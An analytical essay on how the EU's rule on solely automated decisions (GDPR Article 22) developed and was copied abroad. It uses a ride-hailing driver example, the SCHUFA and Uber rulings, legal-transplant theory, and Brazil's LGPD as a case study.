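# What happens when rules on automated decision-making are transplanted across legal systems

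## The European rule on automated decisions and how it spread

Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. The European Union's main data protection statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018. Most of it covers how organisations handle data, including when they may collect it, how long they may keep it and who may see it. Article 22 instead limits important decisions that software makes alone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application, and gives people rights against them. An automated decision rule is any provision of this kind. Many countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia now have one that they copied or adapted from a European text.

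A legal transplant is a rule that one legal system takes from another. Lawyers disagree about whether such a rule still does the same thing for people in practice after the move. A copy of Article 22 has to be judged against what the original does in Europe, which is rather less than its wording suggests.

The provisions are easier to compare through one example, a driver who earns her living through a ride-hailing app. One morning she cannot log in, and the company tells her in a message that it has closed her account for fraud. Software flagged her trips as irregular, no manager looked at the file, and the message does not identify the trips. She wants to know why the software flagged them, and she wants someone with the power to reopen the account to review the decision. Uber drivers brought almost exactly this complaint to the courts in Amsterdam.

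### From a French scandal to Article 22

The rule began in France. In the 1970s a news report revealed a government plan to link all its records on each citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The outcry led to a data protection statute in 1978. Djeffal (2020) traces the provision from that statute to the present in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. The government's 1976 draft covered only courts and public administration. Parliament extended it to private decisions and made it stricter for judges. Under the final Article 2, no administrative or private decision that assessed a person's conduct could rest solely on automated processing that produced a profile of that person. A court could not rely on such a profile even as one input among others.

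The French legislators were mostly guarding against machines that did not yet exist. Their 1977 parliamentary report mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", but conceded that human decisions are fallible too. Few others shared the worry. The early German statutes did not regulate automated decisions, and neither did Convention 108, the first international treaty on data protection. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and larger, opened the treaty for signature in 1981.

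The idea reached the rest of the EU through the 1995 Data Protection Directive, a law that each member state had to write into its own statutes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, started from the French model in 1990. It feared that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow", and that officials would defer to software whose output looked objective. The European Parliament then added exceptions, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rewrote the provision as a right followed by a list of cases in which it did not apply. This became Article 15. Djeffal observes that a flat ban had become a more qualified rule, whose exceptions depended on protecting the person's legitimate interests.

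The rule nearly changed again during negotiations over the GDPR. Parliament wanted it to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which would have included many systems that advise a human official. The final compromise kept only "solely", and much of the later litigation concerns that word.

| | French statute, 1978 | Directive, Article 15, 1995 | GDPR, Article 22, 2016 |
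|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Prohibition | Right that states must grant | Right, which the EU's highest court reads as a prohibition |
| Decisions covered | Assessments of human conduct that rest on an automated profile | Solely automated evaluations of personal aspects, with legal or significant effects | Solely automated decisions, with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Exceptions | None | Contract; authorising law | Contract; authorising law; explicit consent |
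| Safeguards in the article | None | Suitable measures, such as a chance to put one's point of view | At least human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest |

The three columns matter beyond Europe because countries copied the rule at different times, and so copied different rules.

### What Article 22 requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on EU law, first interpreted the article in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held about her and how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers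 made the decisions.

The judges set out three conditions that a case must meet. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. The referring German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the scoring is itself a decision. The Court's main reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it did not know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning would apply to an outside firm that sold fraud scores to the driver's app company, if the company nearly always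 followed them.

The second condition is harder. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities, which supervise and enforce these laws, treat a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful" human intervention. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, explains that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data. Clicking "confirm" on whatever the software proposes is not meaningful intervention. Courts and authorities therefore look at how an organisation works in practice, including its reporting lines and staff training.

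A decision has legal effects if it affects someone's rights or status, including rights under a contract. "Similarly significant" covers serious practical consequences, and the GDPR's preamble gives automatic credit refusals and online recruitment without human involvement as examples. Closing the driver's account ends her contract and cuts off her income, so she can easily meet this condition.

Article 22 still allows a decision that meets all three conditions if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards, and the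 CJEU held that these must include at least the same three rights. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with further safeguards in either case.

The words "at least" allow further measures. Djeffal reads the article as a duty to design systems around people's rights, using the mix of measures that suits each case. He argues that explaining a tax-fraud detection system to its targets might defeat its purpose, and that independent oversight could protect people better. This is a scholar's proposal that no judgment discussed here adopts, but Djeffal describes a real difficulty with fixed lists of rights, and a country that copies the list will face it too.

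### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22 says that a person "shall have the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. For years scholars disagreed about whether this lets a company make such decisions until someone objects, or prohibits them unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains.

If the rule is a right rather than a ban, the person affected carries the burden of invoking it. The driver in the example may not know that software closed her account, so such a right would be of little use to her. Djeffal adds that if liability depends on individual objections, a company may break the rule and expect most people to stay silent. The plain wording still favors reading the rule as a right, because the drafters used that word and could easily have written a ban, as the French had done.

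In SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the CJEU held that the provision is a "prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if nobody invokes it individually. The ruling binds only courts in the EU. Countries that copied the words "right not to be subject to" before the ruling did so while their meaning was still disputed, and their courts may choose the weaker reading, under which a person must invoke the right.

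### The right to an explanation

Three other articles make Article 22 usable. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people in advance that it makes such decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, and some scholars concluded that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

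The CJEU disagreed with them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the judgment, a mobile operator had turned a customer away because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The information that the credit agency later gave her showed very good credit standing. When she asked how both could be true, the agency cited trade secrecy.

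The Court held that Article 15 gives her a genuine right to an explanation, and tied it to Article 22 because people cannot contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, since most people could do nothing with it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, excluded access wherever it would endanger a business secret.

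This right is strong in law, but the customer in the same case struggled to enforce it. An Austrian court had already found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and that ruling was final and enforceable. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it but declined, on the ground that the agency had told her enough. More than five years later, she was still litigating over what the agency had to tell her.

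### The driver cases in Amsterdam

The closest match to the driver's story comes from the Netherlands, where Uber has its European head office. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. It sided with Uber on the closed accounts. Software had flagged suspected fraud, but two employees of a risk team had to agree before an account was closed, and the court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*. The drivers also lost on the software that matches them with passengers. The court considered matching to be fully automated but not significant enough in its effects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *At the intersection of AI and Data Protection law*, which reports on a 2021 panel where Uber's own data protection officer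 presented the rulings. Ola lost on the penalties it automatically deducted from drivers' earnings. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had previously ordered a company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of the earlier rulings in Uber's favour. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the judges looked closely at the role of the two employees. Uber described internal protocols that required its staff to examine facts beyond the software's output. For three of the four drivers, it could not show what difference the staff had made or that anyone had contacted the drivers before closing their accounts, and those three won. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver first, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

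One conversation was therefore enough to take a case outside Article 22. This roughly serves the rule's purpose, since the interviewed driver had a chance to answer the accusation and the other three did not. A critic could still say it gives companies an easy way to avoid the rule.

The appeal judges also ordered both companies to disclose much more about how their systems worked. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the requests covered ride matching, fare calculation and fraud scores, and that the court largely granted them. The companies had to reveal the factors their software considered and, in aggregate, how it weighted them. They could not use trade secrecy to justify withholding everything. Metikoš regrets that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, although the text can be read more broadly, as the Austrian data protection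 authority had done in 2020. Under this ruling, a person therefore has no right to an explanation when an official rejects them on a computer's advice.

In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, the Dutch courts found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The App Drivers & Couriers Union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange had supported the drivers.

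In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber just under €825 million, relying on Article 22 and the information duties in Article 13, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that only one fine under European privacy law has been higher. Uber's software closed accounts without human review between 2018 and 2022, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against the company also remain unresolved.

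A collective action followed within weeks (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). It concerns everyday pay rather than closed accounts. The foundation behind it, Stichting WIE International, argues in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber breaches Article 22 each time its software sets a driver's fee or allocates a ride. The foundation is suing for drivers in six EU countries and the United Kingdom. Its economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are one side's preliminary figures, and no court has yet tested them.

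### Where European use is thin

The Uber litigation is the exception. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that SCHUFA gave the CJEU its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. By then the rule had been in EU law for 28 years. A survey of the case law in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), two of whose authors had acted for Dun & Bradstreet, found only two CJEU judgments that directly address automated decisions under the GDPR, both on credit scoring. Two more cases, on phone bills and the random assignment of Polish judges, were pending in October 2025, but they mainly concern the EU's separate AI Act and the right to a fair trial.

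The rule's bigger limit is that it covers only fully automated decisions. Palmiotto compared the legal definition with the systems that European governments use in migration and asylum, and found that most assist officials rather than replace them. Only approvals were fully automated. Norway, for example, grants some residence and citizenship applications automatically but passes every doubtful one to a caseworker. Refusals, which people most want to challenge, fall outside the rule because a person signs them.

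Some of the worst harm also falls outside the rule. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, a risk-scoring system flagged families for suspected fraud. Thousands went into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. Palmiotto stresses that the system did not make the decisions. The SCHUFA ruling may narrow this gap, since a score that plays a "determining role" now counts as a decision. Palmiotto doubts that this reasoning will transfer easily to other fields. In SCHUFA, the evidence that banks followed the score was unusually clear, whereas an official who sees a risk flag can nearly always say that other factors mattered too.

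In Europe, the driver has a real but slow remedy. She can demand an explanation from the company, complain to her data protection authority, or sue, and the company then has to show that a person considered her case before it closed her account. If a manager interviewed her first, she will probably lose on Article 22. If nobody did, she has a good claim, though the Amsterdam drivers waited two years between their first ruling and their win on appeal, and they were backed by organisations with the resources to wait.

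### How the rule travelled

The rule spread beyond the EU by several routes, and the most direct is the adequacy decision. The GDPR, like the 1995 Directive before it, restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one, companies must put other safeguards in place or risk claims like the one Stichting WIE International is now making against Uber over more than two years of transfers to the United States. A government that wants its firms to process European data has a commercial reason to pass a law similar to the EU's, and the simplest way to do that is to copy all the rights in the EU law, including the rule on automated decisions.

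Countries seeking an EU adequacy decision are not under equal pressure to adopt every European data protection rule. Argentina obtained a decision for its law of 2000, which contains a rule on automated decisions. Japan obtained one in 2019, yet the Future of Privacy Forum found no specific provision on automated decisions in Japan's law when it compared seven jurisdictions in 2021. Adequacy is a good explanation for why countries adopt European-style data protection laws, but a weaker one for why they include this particular rule.

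The European rule also spread through Convention 108, which states outside Europe can join. Several in Africa and Latin America have done so. The 1981 text does not mention automated decisions, but the 2018 update, Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The update did not bind any state when Djeffal surveyed the treaty's members outside the EU in 2020, but many of them already had a rule on automated decisions. Its wording tended to show which European text they had worked from. Morocco and Senegal followed the French statute, including its stricter rule for judges. Albania and Armenia stayed close to the 1995 Directive, while Mauritius had already aligned its rule with Article 22. Mexico and Tunisia had no such rule. A few countries went further than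 Europe. Uruguay, for example, requires the controller to disclose the criteria behind an assessment.

Model texts also helped spread the rule, without any treaty. In 2017 the Ibero-American data protection network published standards whose Article 29 closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. The standards are not binding, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Latin American governments take them into account when drafting laws.

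The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad without coercion the Brussels effect. It happens when states copy EU laws into their own, or when firms apply EU rules everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running several. Either can happen without the other. A ride-hailing company that sets up a review desk for its drivers in Lisbon might extend it to Nairobi even though no Kenyan law requires it. A country can also enact Article 22 word for word without the company changing anything.

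Countries that copy the European rule sometimes look to European case law as well. Serbia's statute mirrors the GDPR, and BDK Advokati advises readers there to treat rulings like the Amsterdam one as guidance for complying with local law. Countries that copied an older version can use less of the case law. For example, the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rests on a right to contest the decision, which neither the French article of 1978 nor Article 15 of the Directive contains.

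## The debate on whether borrowed rules keep their function

Comparative lawyers, who study how legal systems differ and influence one another, have argued since the 1970s about whether a rule keeps its function when another country copies it. Most of them wrote about contracts, divorce or Roman law rather than software, but their theories lead to different conclusions about what the driver can expect if she lives in a country outside Europe that has copied Article 22.

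### Whether rules can move at all

Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, took the optimistic view. His *Legal Transplants* (1974) argued that borrowing is the main way law changes and that it is "socially easy", against the common belief that a society's law grows out of that society and reflects it. One set of rules on the property of married couples, for example, passed from the Visigoths to the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western American states. These societies had little in common, so the rules cannot have depended closely on any of them. Watson attributed borrowing to the habits of lawyers, who have to argue from authority. A newly invented rule has no authority, unlike one that already exists elsewhere.

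This evidence shows that transplanted rules survive, but not that they work. Watson thought comparative lawyers should ask whether similar rules exist in different places and leave aside how those rules operate in society. By that standard, a transplant could be successful even if nobody had ever used the provision.

In *A impossibilidade de "transplantes jurídicos"*, the Portuguese translation of his 1997 English article, Pierre Legrand denies that legal transplants happen. A rule, he argues, consists of words and their meaning. The meaning depends partly on the people who interpret the words, who bring assumptions they absorbed from their language, schooling and legal training, mostly without noticing. Those assumptions don't move with the text, so only "a meaningless form of words" crosses the border. The recipient gives the words a different meaning, which for Legrand makes it a different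 rule.

His main example is the 1982 English case *O'Reilly v Mackman*. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that people with public law claims had to use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit. English lawyers had been attracted to the French version of the distinction between public and private law. In France, the distinction had developed alongside inquisitorial proceedings and judges with expertise in administration. England had neither, and its lawyers had a long dispute over which procedure suited which case.

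Legrand sets a very high standard for a successful transplant. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, replies that communication is never complete even between people who share a language, and that several legal systems manage to enact the same law in more than one language. He accepts that local interpreters reshape what they borrow, but holds that they still receive some of the original meaning. Experience inside the EU supports him, since the Austrian data protection authority and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about who has a right to an explanation under the same regulation, the GDPR. If a court in Nairobi interprets a borrowed rule differently from the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, that alone does not prove that the transplant failed. Legrand also concedes that he asserts some cultural differences without first demonstrating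 them empirically.

Watson later replied that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses. For Legrand, a transplant would have to keep its original meaning, and Watson agreed that this does not happen. Watson meant the copying of rules, concepts and institutions, and had never expected a copied rule to work exactly as it did in its original legal system. He claimed only that two countries with the same rule become much more alike than they would otherwise be. This resolves much of the dispute, but it gives legislators little help. Both men accept that a rule changes when it moves, but they don't explain when that change stops the rule from doing what it did for people.

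### Who stands behind the rule

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Otto Kahn-Freund (1974) placed legal rules on a range from those that move like a carburettor, which works in another car if the mechanic fits it properly, to those that move like a kidney, which the new body may reject. Most lie in between. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu had listed the things that tie a law to its country, including climate, economy, religion, manners and the form of government, and had thought it a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another. Kahn-Freund argued that industry, travel and mass media had weakened most of these ties, while political differences had grown. He concluded that legislators should ask how closely a rule depends on the distribution of power in the source country, including its constitution and its organised groups, such as unions, business associations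 and churches.

His examples are counterintuitive. Divorce law is bound up with religion and custom, yet England took even its details from Australia and New Zealand. Borrowing ought to be easy in commercial law, and Britain did accept international rules on bills of lading (shipping documents). But it refused to sign the 1930 and 1931 conventions on bills of exchange (written orders to pay), because English lawyers had codified their own law on these in 1882, were attached to it, and had the power to keep it.

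Kahn-Freund also distinguished between borrowing to unify a country's law with that of other countries, borrowing to catch up with a social change that has already happened, and borrowing to bring one about. He thought the problem of transplantation was sharpest in the last case. Copies of Article 22 can serve both the first purpose and the last. A government that wants an adequacy decision is borrowing for the sake of trade, and it may get the decision as soon as the law is in place. The driver needs the same article to change how a company treats her, which takes a good deal more than passing the law.

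Graziadei distrusts theories that explain a transplant's success by how well the rule "fits" its new home. He writes that the evidence for them is usually anecdotal, and that the remaining differences between English and Scottish contract law are hard to explain with such theories. He adds that transplants often fail for narrower reasons, such as opposition from people who would lose from the change. Kahn-Freund could accept that last point, since he considered organised interests the most important factor. A harder problem for his theory is that he gave no way to measure in advance how closely a rule is tied to its home politics, so a critic can always say after a failure that the tie must have been close.

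### What a borrowed rule turns into

In *Legal Irritants*, Gunther Teubner (1998) argued that a legal system can change a borrowed rule, and be changed by it, rather than simply accept or reject it. He studied a 1993 European directive that brought the continental principle of good faith into British consumer contracts. Under the directive, a term is unfair if it departs from good faith and tilts the contract heavily against the consumer. A year earlier, British judges had called good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner expected that British lawyers would have to work out a new meaning for good faith, and that the law around it would also change in unplanned ways. Because British and continental economies work differently, he thought that a rule meant to unify European law would create new differences.

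Teubner calls part of this a guess, and he relies on a single example. His theory is also hard to refute, because almost any later change could count as an effect of the irritant. But it does suggest looking at how companies respond to a rule. A company that wants to stay outside a rule on solely automated decisions can put a person at the end of the process. Uber could not show that its two reviewers in Amsterdam had made a difference for three of the four drivers. In a country where no court examines such reviews, the rule might mainly lead companies to employ people who approve automated decisions without really reviewing them.

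The Italian comparatist Rodolfo Sacco offered a way to locate such changes. In his account, a rule has several components, which he called "legal formants": the text legislators enact, the decisions judges make under it and the explanations scholars give. These may not agree. A country that copied Article 22 before the SCHUFA ruling got the statute without settled case law, although Nigeria also tried to import European case law through a clause that makes European judgments persuasive.

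Graziadei describes an older example of this. French courts built a broad system of strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on one civil code provision about damage caused by things in a person's custody. Italy and the Netherlands had adopted the code but did not follow the French courts, and interpreters abroad often stayed closer to the text. The same could happen with Article 22. The CJEU brought credit scores within the rule by reading "decision" broadly, but a court elsewhere could read the word more literally and exclude them without misreading its own statute.

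However, Sacco's scheme covers only the work of legislators, judges and scholars, who can all agree about a rule that no driver has heard of.

### Measuring the transplant effect

Graziadei reports that the World Bank supported 330 projects to strengthen the rule of law between 1990 and 2006, at a cost of almost $3 billion. Many reforms of this kind involve borrowed law, so economists had good reason to ask whether it works. In the best-known study, published in 2003, Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries. They separated countries that developed their formal legal systems internally from those that received them from abroad. Among the recipients, they asked whether a country had adapted the law to local conditions or had a population already familiar with its basic principles.

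They compared these groups on "legality", an index that combines ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that a government will seize property or break its contracts. They found that countries scored worse if they had neither adapted the foreign law they received nor been familiar with it, and they named this the transplant effect. The way a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French or German tradition. Countries with weaker legality also tended to be less economically developed.

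Graziadei doubts this kind of research in general, because the quality of the indicators is a persistent problem and it is hard to tell whether law shapes society or society shapes law. A more important limit for Article 22 is that the study compares whole legal systems, many of them received under colonial rule, and an index of investor risk is little evidence of whether anyone can contest a credit score. The finding still suggests a useful hypothesis about single rules, that a country which rewrites a rule for its own conditions may benefit more from it than one that copies it faithfully.

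### Copies of the GDPR and harmful transplants

Boshe and Goberna Caride apply the sceptical argument to data protection in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa* (2024). They contend that a law must address local problems and fit local legal culture, and that a one-size-fits-all copy of the GDPR does neither. The GDPR gives rights to individuals, whereas they describe African societies as communal. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) does not mention privacy and stresses duties to family and community. The African Union's data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention (2014), requires states to recognise the rights of local communities and the prerogatives of the state alongside individual rights.

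Boshe and Goberna Caride argue that Latin American data protection, by contrast, is not simply a European export, because several constitutions there had already created habeas data, a court action that lets people see, correct or delete information held about them. Guatemala adopted it in 1985 and Brazil in 1988, before the EU had any data protection directive. The action grew out of military rule, when families were searching for relatives who had disappeared. It also covers the files of intelligence agencies, where the GDPR allows states to restrict people's rights.

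The cultural argument is the weaker of the two, and some of the evidence against it comes from their own article. They acknowledge that African states have not carried the treaty's reference to local communities into their national laws, and that almost every African constitution protects privacy. The local changes they list are specific, such as Eswatini's provision for class actions and the requirement in Rwanda, Nigeria and South Africa that companies keep some data inside the country. They report no case of people leaving an individual right unused because they thought communally. A driver who has lost her income has a personal interest in getting it back, wherever she lives. A law that leaves transparency off its list of basic data protection principles could hurt her more than any difference in values. They found this omission in Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania, though they do not know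 whether it was deliberate.

A transplant can also work as intended and do harm. Siems (2018), in *Malicious legal transplants*, calls a transplant "malicious" only if the rule causes harm and someone involved in the transfer intends that harm. One of his examples is the British ban on homosexual acts, which entered the Indian Penal Code in 1860 and then spread to other colonies. Before that, people in most of these places might have faced social rejection or perhaps a small fine, but no criminal penalty. Siems admits that people will disagree about which transplants deserve the label. He excludes rules that merely work badly, so an unused copy of Article 22 would not qualify.

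His survey of why governments borrow rules is more relevant here. Governments copy to save drafting costs, gain prestige, satisfy a stronger partner, or give a domestic group a foreign model to argue from. A government with any of these motives can get what it wanted on the day the law passes, even if nobody enforces it afterwards.

### What each theory predicts for the driver

Suppose the driver's country enacts Article 22 word for word, and the company closes her account as it would in Amsterdam. The theories lead to different expectations.

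| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The rule lasts and brings local law closer to European law. Whether she benefits remains open. | Parliament soon repeals the rule, and it leaves no trace in later law. |
| Legrand | Local judges give "decision" and "right" their own meaning, even when they cite European cases. | Courts in very different legal cultures reach the same results for the same reasons. |
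| Kahn-Freund | She wins if courts, regulators and drivers' groups have enough power of their own. Claims against the state do worse than claims against companies. | A regulator that depends on the government regularly enforces the rule against it. |
| Teubner | The company and the courts respond in ways the drafters did not plan, for example with reviewers in name only. | Courts apply the rule for years while business practice and the surrounding law stay the same. |
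| Sacco | The statute matches the European one, but judgments and commentary may go another way. | Text, case law and scholarship all keep in step with Europe. |
| Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard | She does better if her country adapted the rule or already knew similar rights. | Unfamiliar, literal copies get as much use as adapted ones. |
| Boshe and Goberna Caride | The rule works poorly where it ignores local problems and legal culture. | Literal copies solve local problems in countries with very different legal cultures. |

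Several of these predictions can be true together, so evidence from a single country will rarely distinguish between them. Comparisons are more informative. If people in one country win against companies but lose against ministries under the same article, that supports Kahn-Freund's view. If countries that rewrote the rule use it more than those that copied it, that supports the view of Berkowitz and his colleagues, provided the countries are otherwise similar.

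Kahn-Freund's test looks the most promising for this rule. The driver may face the same multinational in Amsterdam, Nairobi and São Paulo, but the support available to her differs from place to place. In Amsterdam she had a union, a campaign group and courts that could impose daily penalties for non-compliance, none of which is in the text of Article 22.

### Four questions to ask of each country

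Four questions turn these theories into something that evidence can answer:

1. What did the text keep or change?
2. Who can enforce it?
3. Who has used it, and with what result?
4. Does some other law do the same work?

Small changes to a borrowed rule's wording can have large effects. Deleting "solely" would extend the rule to decisions that an official makes on a computer's advice. Deleting the right to human intervention would mean that the driver could complain, but nobody would have to reconsider her case. It also matters whether the rule is modelled on the 1995 Directive or the GDPR.

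To enforce the rules, a data protection authority needs staff, a budget, the power to impose penalties and enough independence to act against the government. Enforcement also depends on whether the driver can go to court herself, whether a union can sue for her, and who pays the legal costs if she loses.

The use of a rule means the complaints, investigations, orders, fines and judgments under it, and what happened afterwards. A count of successful cases would have included the Austrian phone customer's 2019 case, although she was still fighting for an adequate explanation years later.

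Asking whether other laws protect people helps researchers avoid assuming that the public is unprotected because an article goes unused. Comparative lawyers call two different rules functional equivalents when they solve the same problem. Teubner objects that countries may not face the same problem, and Graziadei calls function the most elusive concept in the debate. Both objections are somewhat weaker if the function is narrow and concrete. For a driver who has lost her account, the function is to let her learn why and have someone with the power to restore it review her case. A labour court that orders the company to explain its decision and take her back serves this function, even if its judgment never mentions automation. Asking about other laws also prevents the opposite mistake of crediting a copy of Article 22 with a victory she won under labour law.

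### How to read a thin record

In many countries, a search for cases will find very few. The simplest explanation is that people do not use the rule. They may not know that software made the decision, may never have heard of the right, or may be unable to afford a lawyer. But cases can also be rare because companies comply. If a lender sends every refused application to a trained employee who can reverse the decision, its customers will have little reason to sue.

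Some decisions may also exist but go unpublished. Courts in some countries release only a selection of their judgments, and regulators may settle complaints by letter. Boshe and Goberna Caride describe a preference in African communities for compromise over a verdict with a winner and a loser, and note that Kenya's regulator has drawn up a formal framework for alternative dispute resolution. A complaint settled through mediation may give the driver her account back without leaving a public precedent.

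Different evidence would support each of these explanations. If people are not using the rule, the regulator's annual reports should show few complaints about automated decisions, even where lenders and platforms plainly rely on software. If companies are quietly complying, this should be visible in their appeal procedures, staffing and the number of decisions that reviewers reverse. A privacy notice that promises human review is much weaker evidence, because it takes almost no effort to write. Unpublished decisions may come to light through regulators' statistics, lawyers' accounts or requests for access to records. Where none of these sources exists, a lack of cases cannot show whether the rule works.

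A lack of court judgments does not necessarily mean that companies are complying with a rule. In Europe, the first judgments on Uber's closed accounts came in March 2021, although the closures for which the Dutch authority later fined the company had begun in 2018.

The comparison also has to account for how long each law has been in force. The Dutch fine came more than eight years after the GDPR began to apply, and a statute that took effect in 2020 or 2021 is not yet that old.

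## Brazil: a right that is argued mainly in court

Brazilians use their rule on automated decisions mostly by suing. *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found 230 judgments from a single year that cite it, while the national regulator was still working out what the rule requires. The rule is weaker than the European one on the two points that matter most to the driver. It does not forbid a company to close her account by software alone, and it no longer requires a person to review the decision.

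### A right to ask for a review

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, known by its Portuguese initials LGPD, was enacted in August 2018 and took effect in September 2020. Much of its structure resembles the GDPR's, but its Article 20 differs from the GDPR's Article 22. Article 20 lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile.

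| | GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | LGPD, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition in principle, with three exceptions | Software may decide, and the person may then request a review |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated, affecting the person's interests |
| Review | At least human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest | A review, with no word on who or what carries it out |
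| Explanation | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Clear and adequate information about criteria and procedures, on request |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs the competing interests | The company may withhold secrets, and the regulator may then audit for discrimination |

The Brazilian rule covers more decisions than the European one. "Affects her interests" is a lower threshold than "similarly significant" effects. The Brazilian rule also expressly mentions credit profiles, which would make it harder for a Brazilian credit agency to argue, as SCHUFA did, that it makes no decisions.

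Brazilian law gives the driver a weaker right than European law does. Companies in both places need a legal ground for using her data, but a Brazilian company needs no special justification for leaving the decision to software. She has to discover that software closed her account and then ask for a review, so Djeffal's warning about rights that depend on individual objections applies in full. The company also has less reason than Uber had in Amsterdam to involve a person beforehand, because it could close the account and wait for a complaint.

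The law that Congress passed in 2018 required a "natural person" to carry out the review. President Michel Temer removed those words that December through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law while Congress considers it. In 2019 Congress passed a new paragraph restoring human review, which required the regulator to consider a company's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph that July, and Congress did not override him. The official reasons were that human review would make many business models unworkable, especially for start-ups, and would disrupt credit analysis, affecting lending and even inflation.

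The cost argument has some force for a lender that refuses thousands of small loans a day. But a review happens only when somebody asks for one, and the vetoed paragraph already allowed for lighter duties on small firms. The veto also means a company can now argue that running the data through software a second time counts as a review, even though the answer will be the same if neither the data nor the program has changed.

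### Older roots in credit law

Article 20 owes a good deal to Law 12.414, a Brazilian statute of 2011 that regulates registers of people's repayment histories. The statute gives people in a register the right to know the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis, subject to business secrecy, and to ask a lender to review a decision made exclusively by automated means. Like Article 20, which followed seven years later in the LGPD, it does not prohibit such decisions. The 2011 drafters may have had the EU's 1995 Directive in mind, but by 2018 Brazilian lawyers knew the right as part of their own credit law.

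They also had case law on it. In November 2014 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court on the interpretation of federal statutes, ruled on many lawsuits against credit scoring (REsp 1.419.697). It held that scoring was lawful and did not need the consumer's consent. The formula was a business secret, but consumers could ask which personal data had gone into their score and where the data came from. They could also claim damages if the agency used sensitive or excessive information, or if a lender refused them because of wrong or outdated data. In 2015 the court summarised the main points in Súmula 550, a formal statement of its case law.

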